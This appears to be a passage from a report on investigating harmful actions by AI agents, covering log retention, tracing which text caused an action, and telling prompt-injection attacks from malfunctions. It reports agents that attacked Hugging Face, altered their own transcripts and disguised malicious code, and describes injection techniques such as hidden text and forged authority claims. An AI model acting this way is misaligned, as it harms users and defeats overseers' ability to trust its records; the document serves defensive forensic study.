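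Delayed harm is especially hard to investigate. If a false memory note written in March causes harm in June, a store that keeps records for 30 days will already have deleted the session that produced the note. Anthropic lets an organisation's owners export audit logs covering the past 180 days, which would still include March, but those logs identify chats and omit their titles and content. The investigator might learn that the session took place but not what the agent read in it.

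Web pages change as well. Ezell and colleagues suggest that incident reports link to archived copies of a tool's public documentation from the time of the incident. The pages an agent read during its task need archiving too. A public archive may not have a copy from the right hour, and a website can serve an agent different text from what it shows other visitors, so the only reliable copy is the one the harness received.

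Other organisations hold some of the evidence. In the payment example, the company has the harness log, the model's developer may have the full prompts and the model's reasoning, the mail provider has delivery records, and the bank knows more about the receiving account. The developer may withhold the reasoning to protect trade secrets, and the mail provider has other customers' privacy to consider. Ezell and colleagues found no dedicated, secure system for sharing such material, and they note that uncertainty about legal liability discourages companies from documenting incidents at all. Sharing was easier after the Hugging Face break-in because both companies wanted to know what had happened and were willing to talk.

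An investigator should therefore first secure the records that will disappear soonest. On the first day, that usually means asking each outside organisation to preserve its records, even if agreeing on who may see them will take weeks.

### Six days at OpenAI

The outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident had access that few investigators will get. Two METR staff and one Redwood Research employee spent six days at OpenAI, over three visits between 29 July and 16 August 2026. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), their evidence was about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' unedited reasoning, more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' main message board, and conversations with nine OpenAI researchers.

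The first selection of transcripts was badly incomplete. OpenAI had chosen about 285 by searching for signs of known steps in the intrusion. To check coverage, the investigators took a random sample of messages from the board and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. They could match only three of the 15 messages about the attack on Hugging Face. A more careful search by OpenAI matched six, and a larger test suggested that the selection contained roughly 30 percent of the relevant activity.

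OpenAI then supplied the transcripts of agents that had used the main message board during the incident, whatever they had done there. That raised coverage to a little over 90 percent of the agents' activity on the board. Using one record to measure the gaps in another is worth copying in much smaller cases. A company could check whether ten payments from its bank statement all appear in the agent's log. The episode also shows the danger of collecting evidence by searching for what investigators already suspect. A search for signs of intrusion will mostly return intrusions and may miss an agent's innocent or merely confused behaviour.

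Several gaps remained. The agents had also communicated through other channels, and restarts of their working environments had erased some activity. The transcripts lacked times for individual actions, so the investigators estimated them and checked their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. They could request data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves or run the model mainly responsible, which OpenAI had deactivated.

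The agreed scope also limited which causes the investigators could examine. One OpenAI researcher mentioned that the company had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why the agents followed one another's messages. The investigators could not pursue this because the scope excluded how the behaviour arose in training. In Ezell and colleagues' terms, they had excellent evidence of context and cognitive errors but very little about system factors.

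Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, far more than three people could read in six days, so the investigators had AI agents do much of the reading and analysis, using about $400,000 worth of free model access from OpenAI. METR calls these agents "often-unreliable". One missed a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and another reported differences between two datasets that did not exist. The agents' summaries also tended to repeat the viewpoint of the agent under examination. In one case, an agent had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description, and the summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. The analysis model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was one of the two models known to have taken part in the attack, and METR could not rule out that it had misled the investigators. METR still judged that the work would have been impossible in the time available without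 the agents' help.

These limits only slightly weaken the main finding that OpenAI's agents carried out the attack in pursuit of their test. Hundreds of transcripts contain both the assignment and the agents' plans, so a missing tenth of the record is unlikely to reverse that finding. The same gap would matter more in a case that depends on a single email, because that email could be in the missing part.

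A complete record can still be inaccurate if agents have altered it. Agents had altered parts of about 7 percent of the transcripts the investigators examined. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator permissions on the system that ran it. METR thought it unlikely that the agents had changed the messages but could not exclude it.

Logs are more trustworthy when a system that the agent cannot reach writes them, and when investigators copy them early. Investigators can also check the agent's log against a record that neither the agent nor its operator controls. If a bank's records show a transfer that is missing from the log, investigators should trust the bank's records and find out why the log is wrong.

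### The payment without the email

Suppose the company in the payment example logged tool arguments but not tool results. Its log contains all 62 tool calls. One opens an email by its identifier, and the last sends 48,000 euros to the new account. The text of the email is missing because it was a tool result, and the company did not keep the compaction summary either.

The log still shows that the agent made the payment and made no call to a telephone tool beforehand. Investigators can also compare the account number in the payment with the one in the email, if the email is still in the mailbox. A mismatch would point to an error by the agent, a software fault or someone tampering with the number along the way.

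The company should save the original email with its headers, the technical lines that record its route from server to server. Headers can expose a forged address, but not a hijacked mailbox. The original may also contain hidden text that does not appear on a clerk's screen. The company can estimate what text the model received by running the saved email through the same version of the harness, and should label the result as a reconstruction in the case file. If the email is no longer in the mailbox, the supplier's sent folder or the mail provider's backups may have a copy. Its disappearance is weak evidence of an attack, because an employee could have deleted it while tidying up.

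The model's developer may still have the summary. After compaction, the harness sent it to the model as part of the next prompt, so a developer that stores prompts for 30 days would have it for that long. If the company asks after that, it may never learn whether the telephone rule was still in the agent's context when the payment went out.

If both texts are lost, the company cannot test for an injected instruction or a dropped rule. It can still ask whether the supplier sent the email, but even a credible denial would not show whether the cause was an attack alone or a mix of attack and malfunction. The case file should list the email's text as "not recorded", so that nobody later assumes the text was checked and no injection was found.

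## Finding the text that moved the agent

Once an investigator has secured the full context, they can look for the passage that led to the harmful action. After a long run, the context may contain tens of thousands of words, most of which had no effect on that action. Several methods can trace a model's output back to particular passages, but most were designed for cases where someone already knows there was an attack.

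### How a long context hides the cause

A passage that the agent read at step 5 can still affect what it does at step 60. *AgentSentry* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes injections that arrive when the agent reads a document, have no visible effect for several steps, and matter only when the agent is about to send or change something. By then the context also contains the user's request and much other text, so the action may have several plausible explanations.

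The harmful steps can also be mixed with legitimate ones. *AgentTracer* (Yao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks an agent to download a software release and upload it to GitHub. The release page contains a malicious instruction. The agent continues with the upload, but it also adds an attacker's access key to the account and later clears its own working memory. An investigator alerted only to the cleared memory has to trace it back to a web page with no obvious connection to it.

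Sometimes the decisive passage is no longer in the context. After compaction, a summary might include a supplier's new account number but not where the number came from. A tracing method can identify that line in the summary, but the investigator then has to repeat the analysis for the earlier step where the model wrote it.

Memory causes the same difficulty across sessions. Yao and colleagues propose searching old logs for the tool call that created or changed the memory note, then tracing the session that contains the call. They found the right entry point in more than 85 percent of 45 such cases, but consider the sample too small for a general conclusion.

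A memory can also mislead an agent when there is no attacker. In *The Why Behind the Action*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) set up a family finance assistant with instructions to be extremely frugal. The user ignored its advice, bought an expensive gaming laptop and reported that the laptop had helped him earn $800. When he later asked about a $1,000 office chair, the assistant recommended it. The sentence about the $800 influenced that recommendation most.

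Some passages have an effect only in combination. *TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "Alice is taller than Bob" and "Bob is taller than Charlie", which together support the answer that Alice is taller than Charlie, though neither does alone. An attacker can exploit this by putting a false claim from a magazine in one passage and an instruction to trust the magazine in another.

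### Removing one passage at a time

The simplest tracing method is *leave-one-out*: remove one passage and measure how much less likely the model becomes to produce the same output. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, define the score as a change in log-probability. For an agent's action A, a context C and a passage sᵢ, it is

score(sᵢ) = log p(A | C) − log p(A | C without sᵢ)

Here p(A | C) is the probability that the model assigns to the exact text of the recorded action. The model can compute this without acting again. Suppose the payment to the new account has a probability of 0.8 with the full context and 0.01 without the supplier's email. The email's score is then log 80, or about 4.4 using natural logarithms. If removing a newsletter lowers the probability only to 0.79, the newsletter's score is about 0.01.

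The calculation takes one pass through the model for each passage, plus one for the full context, so a context of 400 passages needs 401 passes. Liu and colleagues speed up the calculation by reusing computations for text that stays the same, testing whole paragraphs before sentences, and using a smaller model from the same family as a stand-in. Together these shortcuts can make the method more than 300 times faster, with some loss of accuracy. Two defences that protect agents as they run, CausalArmor and the AttriGuard system of He and colleagues, use related tests to check actions before they take effect.

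Redundant passages remain a problem however fast the method is. *TracLLM* gives the example of a question about when the second season of the TV series *Andor* comes out. The context contains an injected instruction to answer "April 22, 2025" and a genuine announcement with the same date. Removing either passage alone hardly changes the answer, because the other remains. Both therefore score close to zero, and an investigator could easily conclude that neither mattered.

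The same could happen in the payment example if the new account number appeared both in the email and in the supplier database. Removing both passages would reveal their influence, but with hundreds of passages there are too many combinations to try them all. Shapley values, a method from game theory, average a passage's effect over many combinations of the others. This deals with redundancy but takes a lot of computation. TracLLM saves time by scoring groups of passages, discarding the weakest groups and splitting the rest until only single passages remain.

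The other copy can also be in the model itself. In *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) point out that a passage may score low because it is irrelevant or because the model learned the same information in training. They built a test from 1,987 cybersecurity questions, each with three passages from a model's training material and three from material it had never seen. None of the four methods they adapted, including AttriBoT and TracLLM, could reliably separate the two sources. A supplier's new account number is unlikely to be in any model's training data, so this problem probably doesn't affect its score, but a general habit, such as paying overdue invoices promptly, could easily come from training.

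### From attention weights to a ranking

*AttnTrace* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) uses *attention weights* instead of removing passages one by one. These are numbers that a language model computes as it processes text. For each output token, the model gives every earlier token a weight, which determines how much that earlier token contributes to the model's internal representation of the output token. The model computes many sets of these weights because it has many layers, each with several attention heads that work in parallel.

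With its standard settings, AttnTrace works as follows:

1. Split the context into passages, for instance of 100 words each.
2. Give the model the instructions, a random 40 percent of the passages and the recorded output, then average the weights between each passage token and the output over all heads and layers.
3. Score each passage in the sample by the average weight of its five highest-scoring tokens.
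4. Repeat this for 30 random samples.
5. Rank the passages by their total score divided by 30, and return the top five.

If e(s, b) is the score of passage s in sample b, the final score is

score(s) = (1/30) × Σ e(s, b)

where the sum covers the samples that contain s.

The third step uses only five tokens because attention tends to concentrate on a few, often full stops, and the weights on the rest are noisy. The random samples help when several passages push the model towards the same output, because those passages divide its attention and each looks less important. If an attacker has planted the same instruction in five passages, a 40 percent sample will contain two of them on average, so each one stands out more.

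In the main test, the contexts averaged about 11,000 words and the researchers inserted the same malicious instruction at five random places. *Precision* is the share of returned passages that contain part of the planted text, and *recall* is the share of all such passages that the method returns. The results for one set of questions, with a small open-weight model, were:

| Method | Precision | Recall | Seconds per case |
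|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.17 | 0.13 | 192 |
| Shapley values | 0.68 | 0.55 | 456 |
| Each passage tested alone | 0.94 | 0.77 | 4 |
| TracLLM | 0.94 | 0.77 | 404 |
| AttnTrace | 0.99 | 0.81 | 22 |

Recall reaches only about 0.8, mainly because a planted instruction can run across two passages. This often left more than five passages to find, and each method returned only five.

The method in the third row does well here because each copy of the instruction works by itself. It would be a poor choice against an attacker who splits an instruction into pieces. When Wang and colleagues split instructions into four fragments, using the same set of questions, AttnTrace reached a precision of 0.78 and a recall of 0.87. Another method that, like the one in the third row, scores each passage independently reached only 0.33 and 0.37.

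AttnTrace can also find malicious text that contains no instruction. In another test, the attacker planted false statements in a knowledge database, and AttnTrace located them with a precision and recall of 0.95 in about eight seconds, so it is also useful for finding poisoned tool outputs.

The test on agent memory used a healthcare agent that retrieves 50 notes for each query. The researchers planted three malicious notes that would make the agent take a harmful action when a query contained a certain trigger phrase. AttnTrace returned five notes, including all three malicious ones. Its recall was therefore 1.0, and its precision was 0.60, the highest possible when only three of the five notes can be malicious. Removing the five notes cut the attack's success rate from 93 percent to 3 percent. AttnTrace can find a harmful note among the ones the agent retrieved, but an investigator still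 needs the memory system's records to learn who wrote the note and when.

### Methods built for injected instructions

*PromptLocate* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2025) looks for text that appears to be injected, whether or not it influenced the output. The method first splits a document into segments wherever the meaning changes sharply from one word to the next. It then uses a detector, a model trained to recognise injected instructions, to find the shortest opening stretch of the document that looks contaminated. It treats the last segment of that stretch as suspect, sets it aside, and repeats the search until the rest looks clean.

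Injected instructions often come with data, such as an account number to use, and the detector tends to miss this data. PromptLocate therefore also checks the text after each suspect segment. If a small language model assigns a lower probability to the rest of the document with this text before it than without it, the text probably doesn't belong there.

On simulated banking tasks from AgentDojo, a set of tests for agents under attack, PromptLocate found injected text with a precision of 0.98 and a recall of 0.96. In the paper's other tests, it took about 11 seconds per document on modest hardware, and it doesn't need access to the model that ran the agent. It works much worse on long contexts. When Wang and colleagues compared it with AttnTrace, about 93 percent of the tokens PromptLocate marked were clean, possibly because its detector wasn't trained on long texts. It would also miss a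 false database entry that contains no instruction. Since it doesn't examine the agent's action, it could flag an injection that the agent had read and ignored.

AgentTracer, published in October 2026, works backwards from the harmful tool call, using the agent's written reasoning to identify which document or result led to each call. It also builds a description of the actions the user's request allowed, their targets and any conditions, and marks the calls that fall outside it. It then traces the marked calls to their source and reports a prompt injection if that source is an external document. Otherwise it does not report one, since the agent may have misunderstood the task or made a mistake in carrying it out.

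Yao and colleagues hid 600 successful attacks among 9,000 harmless tool calls, and AgentTracer identified the log entry where the injection arrived in 94 percent of cases. In a smaller comparison, AgentTracer found the entry in 94 percent of cases, while OpenAI's Codex, working from the raw logs, found it in 70 percent. AgentTracer depends on the agent's reasoning, which a company may not have. When the researchers replaced the links drawn from the reasoning with the order of the calls, accuracy fell from 91 to 74 percent.

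The researchers also examined 100 runs without any injection, and 25 of the 394 steps in those runs really did depart from the user's request. An unauthorised step is therefore weak evidence of an attack. The researchers did not trace these departures to a source, so their results don't show how often AgentTracer would wrongly attribute an agent's own mistake to a document.

### What has to be true before a ranking is useful

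Most of these methods assume that an attack occurred. *PIShield* (Zou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) notes that a tracing method can be used for forensic work only after someone has detected that malicious text influenced the output. AttnTrace's precision of 0.99 comes from cases in which the researchers had planted malicious text that worked, so it does not mean that the top passage in a new case has a 99 percent chance of being malicious. In a case without an attack, none of the returned passages would be malicious.

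The investigator also needs the full context. If the log omits the text of an email, no method can rank that email, and a less important passage may rank first. The result will look just as definite as one from a complete log.

These methods are also harder to use on closed models. AttnTrace needs attention weights, which their developers do not release, and leave-one-out needs probabilities, which they may not provide in full. The usual solution is to run the same context and the recorded output through an open-weight model. Wang and colleagues used a small Llama model to trace the outputs of closed models, including GPT-5, and found between 87 and 92 percent of the planted instructions. They also used it to trace a hidden command in a real research paper of more than 18,000 words, which called for a favourable review. The trace took 36 seconds and ranked the passage with the command first.

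These results are encouraging for obvious commands, which are likely to have a strong effect on any model. A stand-in's ranking is less certain to match the original's for ordinary text, such as a polite email with new bank details, because the two models may respond to it differently. The closed models in the test are also older than the best current ones. An investigator with only a stand-in could try two or three different models and trust the ranking less if their results differ.

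### Some passage always ranks first

A ranking has a first place even when the agent went wrong unprompted. *The Why Behind the Action* shows this well because its authors applied one method to attacks, mistakes and correct behaviour. The method adds the steps of a run to the context one at a time and records how much each step raises the probability of the final action:

gain(i) = log p(A | steps 1 to i) − log p(A | steps 1 to i−1)

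It then scores the sentences in the steps with the largest gains. When an agent leaked a private address, an injected command to ignore all previous instructions ranked first. When a delivery agent correctly moved a parcel from the front door to the garage because of heavy rain, its notes about the rain and the high risk ranked highest. Both rankings were reasonable, but they don't show whether the text was malicious.

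The text that ranks first can also be harmful without being an attack. Google's search assistant once suggested putting glue in pizza sauce because its context included a joke from Reddit. TracLLM can identify the joke as the source of the advice, but the person who wrote it wasn't trying to manipulate a search engine.

Text that the agent wrote itself can also score highly. In the case of the $1,000 chair, the assistant's reply to the news about the laptop scored highly as well. Once an agent has written "I will now pay the new account", it is very likely to make the payment, so an investigator who finds such a sentence with the highest score should ask what led the agent to write it.

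In the payment example, the supplier's email will almost certainly rank first, whether a fraudster or a careless clerk wrote it, because it contains the account number that the agent used. AgentTracer would probably also report a prompt injection in both cases, since the payment broke the telephone rule and the account number came from an external document. The missing rule cannot appear in the ranking, because these methods score only text that is present. The company gets a short list of documents to check, starting with the email and its sender.

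## Judging whether that text was an attack

To conclude that the supplier's email was an attack, an investigator has to establish that it influenced the payment, that it led the agent to do something nobody had authorised, and that its author intended this.

### Influence and authority

Text can shape an agent's action (*influence*) without having the right to order it (*authority*). *Influence Is Not Authority* (Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to send money to Alice but leaves out her account number, which the agent looks up with a banking tool. The number has to influence the transfer, because the agent cannot pay Alice without it, but the tool has no right to decide who gets the money. If the tool's result also contains an instruction to pay Mallory instead, and the agent obeys, the result has changed the recipient without the authority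 to do so.

An agent cannot ignore every instruction in a tool's output. *RAISED* (2026) gives the example of a website that tells the agent to enter a confirmation code from the user's inbox, which the agent has to do to finish the task.

*When Tool Outputs Become Commands* (2026) judges a tool call by whether the user's request and the legitimate work so far justify it. It counts an unjustified call prompted by outside text as a successful injection attack. This rule is sensible for a defence, which should stop a bad payment whoever is behind it, but it would also count a clerk's careless email as an attack. The telephone rule made the 48,000-euro payment unauthorised whoever wrote the email, so the lack of authority does not show whether the writer was a fraudster or a clerk.

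### Attacks that read like ordinary work

Wording is a less reliable clue than it used to be. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective real-world attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, the manipulation of people with plausible lies. Outside researchers reported one example to OpenAI in 2025, an email that follows up on some restructuring documents, lists routine tasks, and mentions that the reader's assistant is fully authorised to submit an employee's name and address to a compliance system. In testing, it worked half the time when the user had asked ChatGPT to research the day's emails. OpenAI says that filters usually miss such attacks because spotting one is as hard as spotting a lie, often without the necessary context.

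Some attacks contain hardly any instruction. To test their defence, AttriGuard, He and colleagues had an attack program search for wording that could get past it. The successful wording was little more than a statement that a certain website had more detailed information, and the agent then visited that website.

In other attacks, the instruction is plain but the resulting action looks normal. *On Task, Off Track* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested injections that ask for something close to what the user wanted. For example, a user asks an agent to schedule a monthly payment of 50, and the injection changes the amount to 51 or moves the date by a day. The researchers tried three injections per case on seven models, using the AgentDojo tests. Injections that aimed for a slightly wrong result succeeded in 7.5 to 32.4 percent of cases, depending on the model, compared with 1.5 to 5.9 percent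 for those that aimed for something unrelated, such as a changed password. The gap is approximate because the checks for success differed somewhat. An investigator who looks only for strange actions could easily miss this kind of attack.

*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) tests whether detectors can recognise a false claim of authority from the text alone, using 4,200 pairs of business emails that differ in one clause. In one pair, the first email says that company policy has pre-authorised the reader's assistant to send acknowledgements, and the second says only that an automated reply would be fine. Two of Meta's injection detectors scored 0.43 and 0.59 at telling the two types apart, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Even a much better detector would struggle, because whether the claim is true depends on what the user has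 authorised, which cannot be determined from the email.

Their paper also contains a proof that applies to such cases. Suppose an email says that the department head has approved a refund. The approval may be real, or an attacker may have invented it. If the agent cannot check, it has the same information either way and must pay with the same probability, p. It therefore carries out the attack with probability p and refuses the legitimate refund with probability 1 − p, so it can reduce one kind of error only by increasing the other. Agents can verify some claims, so the proof does not cover every case.

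An investigator who has only the trace faces the same problem, but has time to ask the department head.

An agent's reasoning can be wrong about who approved an action. In another of Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's tests, an attacking model kept rewriting emails to get an assistant to send a reply that its user had not authorised. The attacker succeeded in 96.7 percent of 150 scenarios, most often by inventing an earlier message from the user and quoting it in the email thread. In one case, the assistant then reasoned that the user had "explicitly stated" the permission. An investigator can check such a quotation against the user's sent folder.

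### Instructions that nobody meant to give

Harmless text can also lead an agent to act without authority. *Agentic AI Security* (2025), a survey, calls this unintentional prompt injection. For example, when the user had asked only for a summary of the inbox, an assistant based on the open model Llama 3.3 replied to 54 percent of the paired emails that claimed authority and 50 percent of the neutral ones, whose senders had only made an ordinary request or mentioned that an automatic reply would be fine. An unauthorised reply was therefore almost no evidence that the email had contained a false claim.

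An agent can also treat permission for one request as permission for another. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian gave agents messages in which a colleague asked for two things: an internal task the agent was allowed to do, such as creating a ticket, and an unapproved message to an outside company. GPT-5.2 sent the outside message in 65 percent of cases, GPT-5.4 in 34 percent and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6 percent. When the user had said that outside messages needed approval, the rates fell to 12 percent for GPT-5.2 and zero for the other two. These models are no longer the newest, but the results suggest that if compaction removed such a rule, a colleague's request could cause harm without anyone having attacked the agent.

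Text that is clearly an injection may still not be an attack. When Google searched archived web pages for injections, it found many in research papers, educational posts and security articles. An agent that obeys an example in such an article has malfunctioned, because the writer was explaining injections to people. The injections that remained after Google removed false positives were written for AI, but according to SecurityWeek only some were malicious. Others included pranks, search engine optimisation, helpful guidance for AI systems and attempts to keep agents away. A line that tells agents to leave a website might ruin a user's task, although its author only wanted to protect the site.

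### The case for treating influence as a sign of attack

CausalArmor and AttriGuard both treat influence as evidence of an attack. Kim, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalArmor*, argue that the user's request normally provides most of the support for an important action, such as sending money. In a successful injection, that support collapses and a piece of outside text takes over. They measure support with the leave-one-out method, adjusted for the length of the action, and compare the two sources:

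margin = support from the user's request − support from the strongest outside passage

With the cut-off at zero, CausalArmor flags an action when the margin is negative, meaning that a particular outside passage influenced the action more than the user's request did. Kim and colleagues do not treat weak influence from the request as enough to indicate an attack, because a merely confused agent may show it too.

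AttriGuard proposes a subtler test. It argues that benign and malicious actions have different causes. In ordinary work, the user's request gives the agent its reason to act, and outside text only supplies facts. An injection must also supply the reason, because it has to divert the agent to something the user did not ask for. So if a program removes whatever in the outside text could direct the agent but keeps the facts, the agent should still take a legitimate action but no longer take an injected one.

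AttriGuard applies this test before each tool call. A language model rewrites what the agent has read so that structured data becomes plain sentences and commands become reports. For example, "You should send the report" becomes "The text states that the report should ..." A stricter setting also weakens any reasons the text gives for acting. AttriGuard then gives the agent's model the original task, the agent's earlier actions and the rewritten text, and asks for the next action again. If the model makes exactly the same call, AttriGuard allows it. If the model uses the same tool with different details, a second model judges whether the original call fits the user's task. If the model does not use that tool, AttriGuard blocks the call.

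He and colleagues call the quantity behind this test the *control effect* of outside text on a tool call c:

control effect(c) = log p(c | original context) − log p(c | context without the commanding force)

Since these probabilities are often unavailable, AttriGuard checks whether the call survives the rewriting instead.

He and colleagues protected four models with AttriGuard and tested them on AgentDojo, where none of four standard attacks succeeded against any of the models. Attackers who knew how AttriGuard worked and had 200 tries succeeded in 6.6 percent of cases with one model and 9.8 percent with another. All of these successful attacks had the same goal of making the agent visit a website, which could easily look like part of its research.

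He et al. acknowledge that their method has limits when users delegate decisions to outside text. If a user tells an agent to complete a to-do list, anyone who can edit the list can add a harmful item without having to persuade the agent any further. They excluded such cases from their tests. They also note that their method cannot verify whether the text is authentic.

### The same payment with a different source

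Ahad and colleagues tested whether this kind of evidence can separate authorised from unauthorised actions. They first looked at 29 important decisions in benign tasks. When the user had supplied the value the agent needed, the user's request had more influence than outside text in 75 percent of the relevant cases. When the agent had to look the value up, this fell to 17 percent. So an agent doing a benign task can produce the pattern that CausalArmor associates with an attack.

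Natural tasks differ in many ways, so the researchers also constructed 24 cases, from which they derived 96 conditions. The cases covered sending money or email and adding someone to a calendar event or Slack workspace. Within each case, the researchers kept the user's authorisation, the action and its intended effect the same. They changed only whether the user or a legitimate tool supplied one necessary value, such as Alice's account number. They then calculated a margin like CausalArmor's with two models, Llama and Gemma. A lower margin looks more like an attack.

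For comparison, they also scored an unauthorised version of each action, for example one that paid Mallory instead of Alice.

| | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Cases in which the harmless change of source lowered the score | 24 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Average change in score from the harmless change | −1.18 | −1.01 |
| Average difference between the unauthorised and the authorised action | −0.53 | −0.46 |
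| Cases in which the harmless change moved the score farther than the loss of authorisation | 23 of 24 | 14 of 24 |

Unauthorised actions did get more attack-like scores on average. But moving Alice's account number from the user's message to a tool result usually changed the score more than paying the wrong person did. With the cut-off at zero, the test flagged 43 percent of the harmless conditions with Llama and 55 percent with Gemma. A cut-off strict enough to avoid all these false alarms caught only 25 percent of the unauthorised actions with Llama and 38 percent with Gemma.

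The researchers had to reconstruct CausalArmor's calculation from the published description because its code was not available. However, the main result follows directly from the method, because removing a passage also removes the facts in it, such as the account number a model needs to make a payment.

AttriGuard is designed to keep the facts, so the researchers tested it separately on the same 24 cases. Over 240 runs of each kind, it blocked 47.1 percent of the authorised actions and 36.3 percent of the unauthorised ones. That difference could be due to chance, because its uncertainty range runs from 36 percentage points fewer unauthorised blocks to 15 points more. The second model blocked 85 percent of the unauthorised actions it examined and 66 percent of the authorised ones. But more of the unauthorised actions never reached it, because they exactly matched the call that the agent's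 model made after the rewriting.

The researchers constructed these cases and chose the unauthorised actions themselves, so the percentages do not show how AttriGuard would perform in everyday use. In a separate test, they let agents carry out 14 tasks that were more natural, from start to finish. When outside text contradicted the user, AttriGuard reduced the share of runs with the unauthorised outcome from 24.3 percent to 2.9 percent. AttriGuard seems to be a useful defence against text meant to take over an agent, but the fact that it blocked an action is weak evidence that the action was unauthorised.

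He and colleagues are probably right that many injections work differently from ordinary information. If the agent no longer takes an action once the outside text is reworded so that it doesn't command anything, the text probably acted as an instruction. That does not show who wrote the instruction or why, and a colleague's innocent request might produce the same result.

The supplier's email is an even harder case. It needs no command. The company already wants to pay the supplier, so the email only has to provide a number. AttriGuard would probably allow the payment whether the email came from a fraudster or a clerk. If both had written the same words, every test that uses only the context would give the same result on average. A false entry in the supplier database would cause a similar problem. *AgentArmor* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) separates the data in a trace from the text that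 directs the agent, but it excludes tools that misreport their output.

### Evidence from outside the model

To learn what the author intended, an investigator needs evidence from outside the model and its context, such as who wrote the text and when, what access they had, who else received it and who benefited.

In July 2025, someone added a data-wiping prompt to the coding assistant Amazon Q. *Hacker Exposes Amazon Q Security Flaws Using Covert Code* (Johnivan, 2025) reports that the project's public change log dates the addition to 13 July and links it to an account with an alias. *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with 'wiper' prompt* (SC Media, 2025) adds that someone claiming responsibility said they had proposed a code change and received administrator credentials. The prompt went out in an official release on 17 July.

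The date in the claim matches the log, which makes the claim more credible, although anyone could have read the date there. Amazon could easily check the credentials in its own records. The motive is less certain. Johnivan reports that the hacker wanted to warn users about security flaws, but the person responsible has an obvious reason to say so. But somebody clearly put the prompt there deliberately, which no analysis of its wording could have proved.

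In the payment example, the company should call the supplier on a number from an old invoice, since a fraudster could have put a false number in the email. If a clerk there confirms writing the email and can explain the new account, an attack is much less likely. If nobody at the supplier recognises the email, the supplier can check its mailbox for unfamiliar logins or new forwarding rules. A real invoice number and the clerk's usual style do not show that the clerk wrote the email, because a fraudster with access to the mailbox could have copied both.

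Timing may also help. It would be suspicious if the sender's web domain was registered only a few days before the email. The email's arrival just before an invoice was due is weaker evidence, because a fraudster and a genuine clerk would both be likely to send new bank details then.

The supplier's other customers may have received the same email, but this would not settle the matter either, because both a fraudster and a clerk might write to all of them. Emails from several unrelated suppliers giving the same new account number would be much stronger evidence of an attack. The company's bank can ask the receiving bank to look for this, even if the receiving bank cannot share the other customers' names.

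Hidden text is also strong evidence of intent. A clerk has no obvious reason to write white text on a white background that tells an assistant to skip a phone call. A visible note to AI assistants is much weaker evidence, because some people now add such notes to be helpful.

The receiving bank may also know who owns the account and what happened to the money. If the account belongs to the supplier's sister company and still holds the 48,000 euros, that would support the explanation that a clerk was careless. An account owned by a stranger who withdrew everything within an hour would suggest fraud. But a person can benefit from a mistake without having caused it, and an attacker may gain nothing if the plan fails.

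### An injection that had no effect

Proof that somebody planted malicious text does not show that the text caused the harm. The malicious prompt in Amazon Q reached users, but AWS (2025), Amazon's cloud division, found that a syntax error had kept it from running. If one of those users had lost files that week, investigators could easily have blamed the prompt even though it had not caused the loss.

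Agents also ignore many of the injections they read. In Gong and colleagues' AgentDojo tests, a single injection that aimed for an unrelated result succeeded at most 2.2 percent of the time, even with no extra defence. The injections were plain instructions without special disguise, so a skilled attacker would do better. Still, an investigator who searches a large inbox may well find an injection that had no effect.

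Suppose the company finds that a newsletter in the same inbox contains a hidden instruction to forward the customer list to an outside address. The agent read the newsletter at step 12 but forwarded nothing. The new account number came from the supplier's email, which a clerk confirms writing. The newsletter was an attempted attack, and the company should report and block it. But unless it also affected the payment, for example by causing the telephone rule to disappear during compaction, a malfunction caused the loss of the 48,000 euros.

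## Re-running the agent to test a suspected cause

The company can test whether the supplier's email caused the 48,000-euro payment by re-running the agent with and without the email. Unlike a ranking of passages, these counterfactual re-runs can also test whether a missing rule contributed to the payment, because the investigator can add text as well as remove it.

One re-run proves very little, however. When Wang and colleagues recreated Summer Yue's inbox case, the agent deleted emails without approval in 30 of 100 runs. An investigator who ran the test only once would probably have seen no unapproved deletions and might have wrongly cleared the agent.

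### Why the same context gives different results

A re-run differs from the original mainly because the model samples each token at random, and small differences grow over a long run. If one word in the agent's plan leads it to open a different email first, every later step starts from a different context.

A model's output often varies between identical runs even at temperature zero, where the software always takes the most likely token and the output should be the same every time. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, describes a test in which an open-weight model produced 80 different texts when given the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. All 1,000 outputs were identical for the first 102 tokens. When they then gave Feynman's birthplace, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with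 "New York City".

The differences come from rounding. Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so the order of a calculation can change its result. For example, a computer may calculate (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ as 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) as 0.1. A server usually processes several customers' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers. When two tokens are almost equally likely, the rounding difference can change which one the model picks. An agent's action can therefore depend on how busy the server was, which the company's log is unlikely to show.

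Thinking Machines Lab wrote software that keeps the order of addition the same for every batch size, and all 1,000 texts then matched. In a separate speed test, the fastest version took 42 seconds instead of 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports a smaller slowdown of about 34 percent for SGLang, a program that runs language models on servers.

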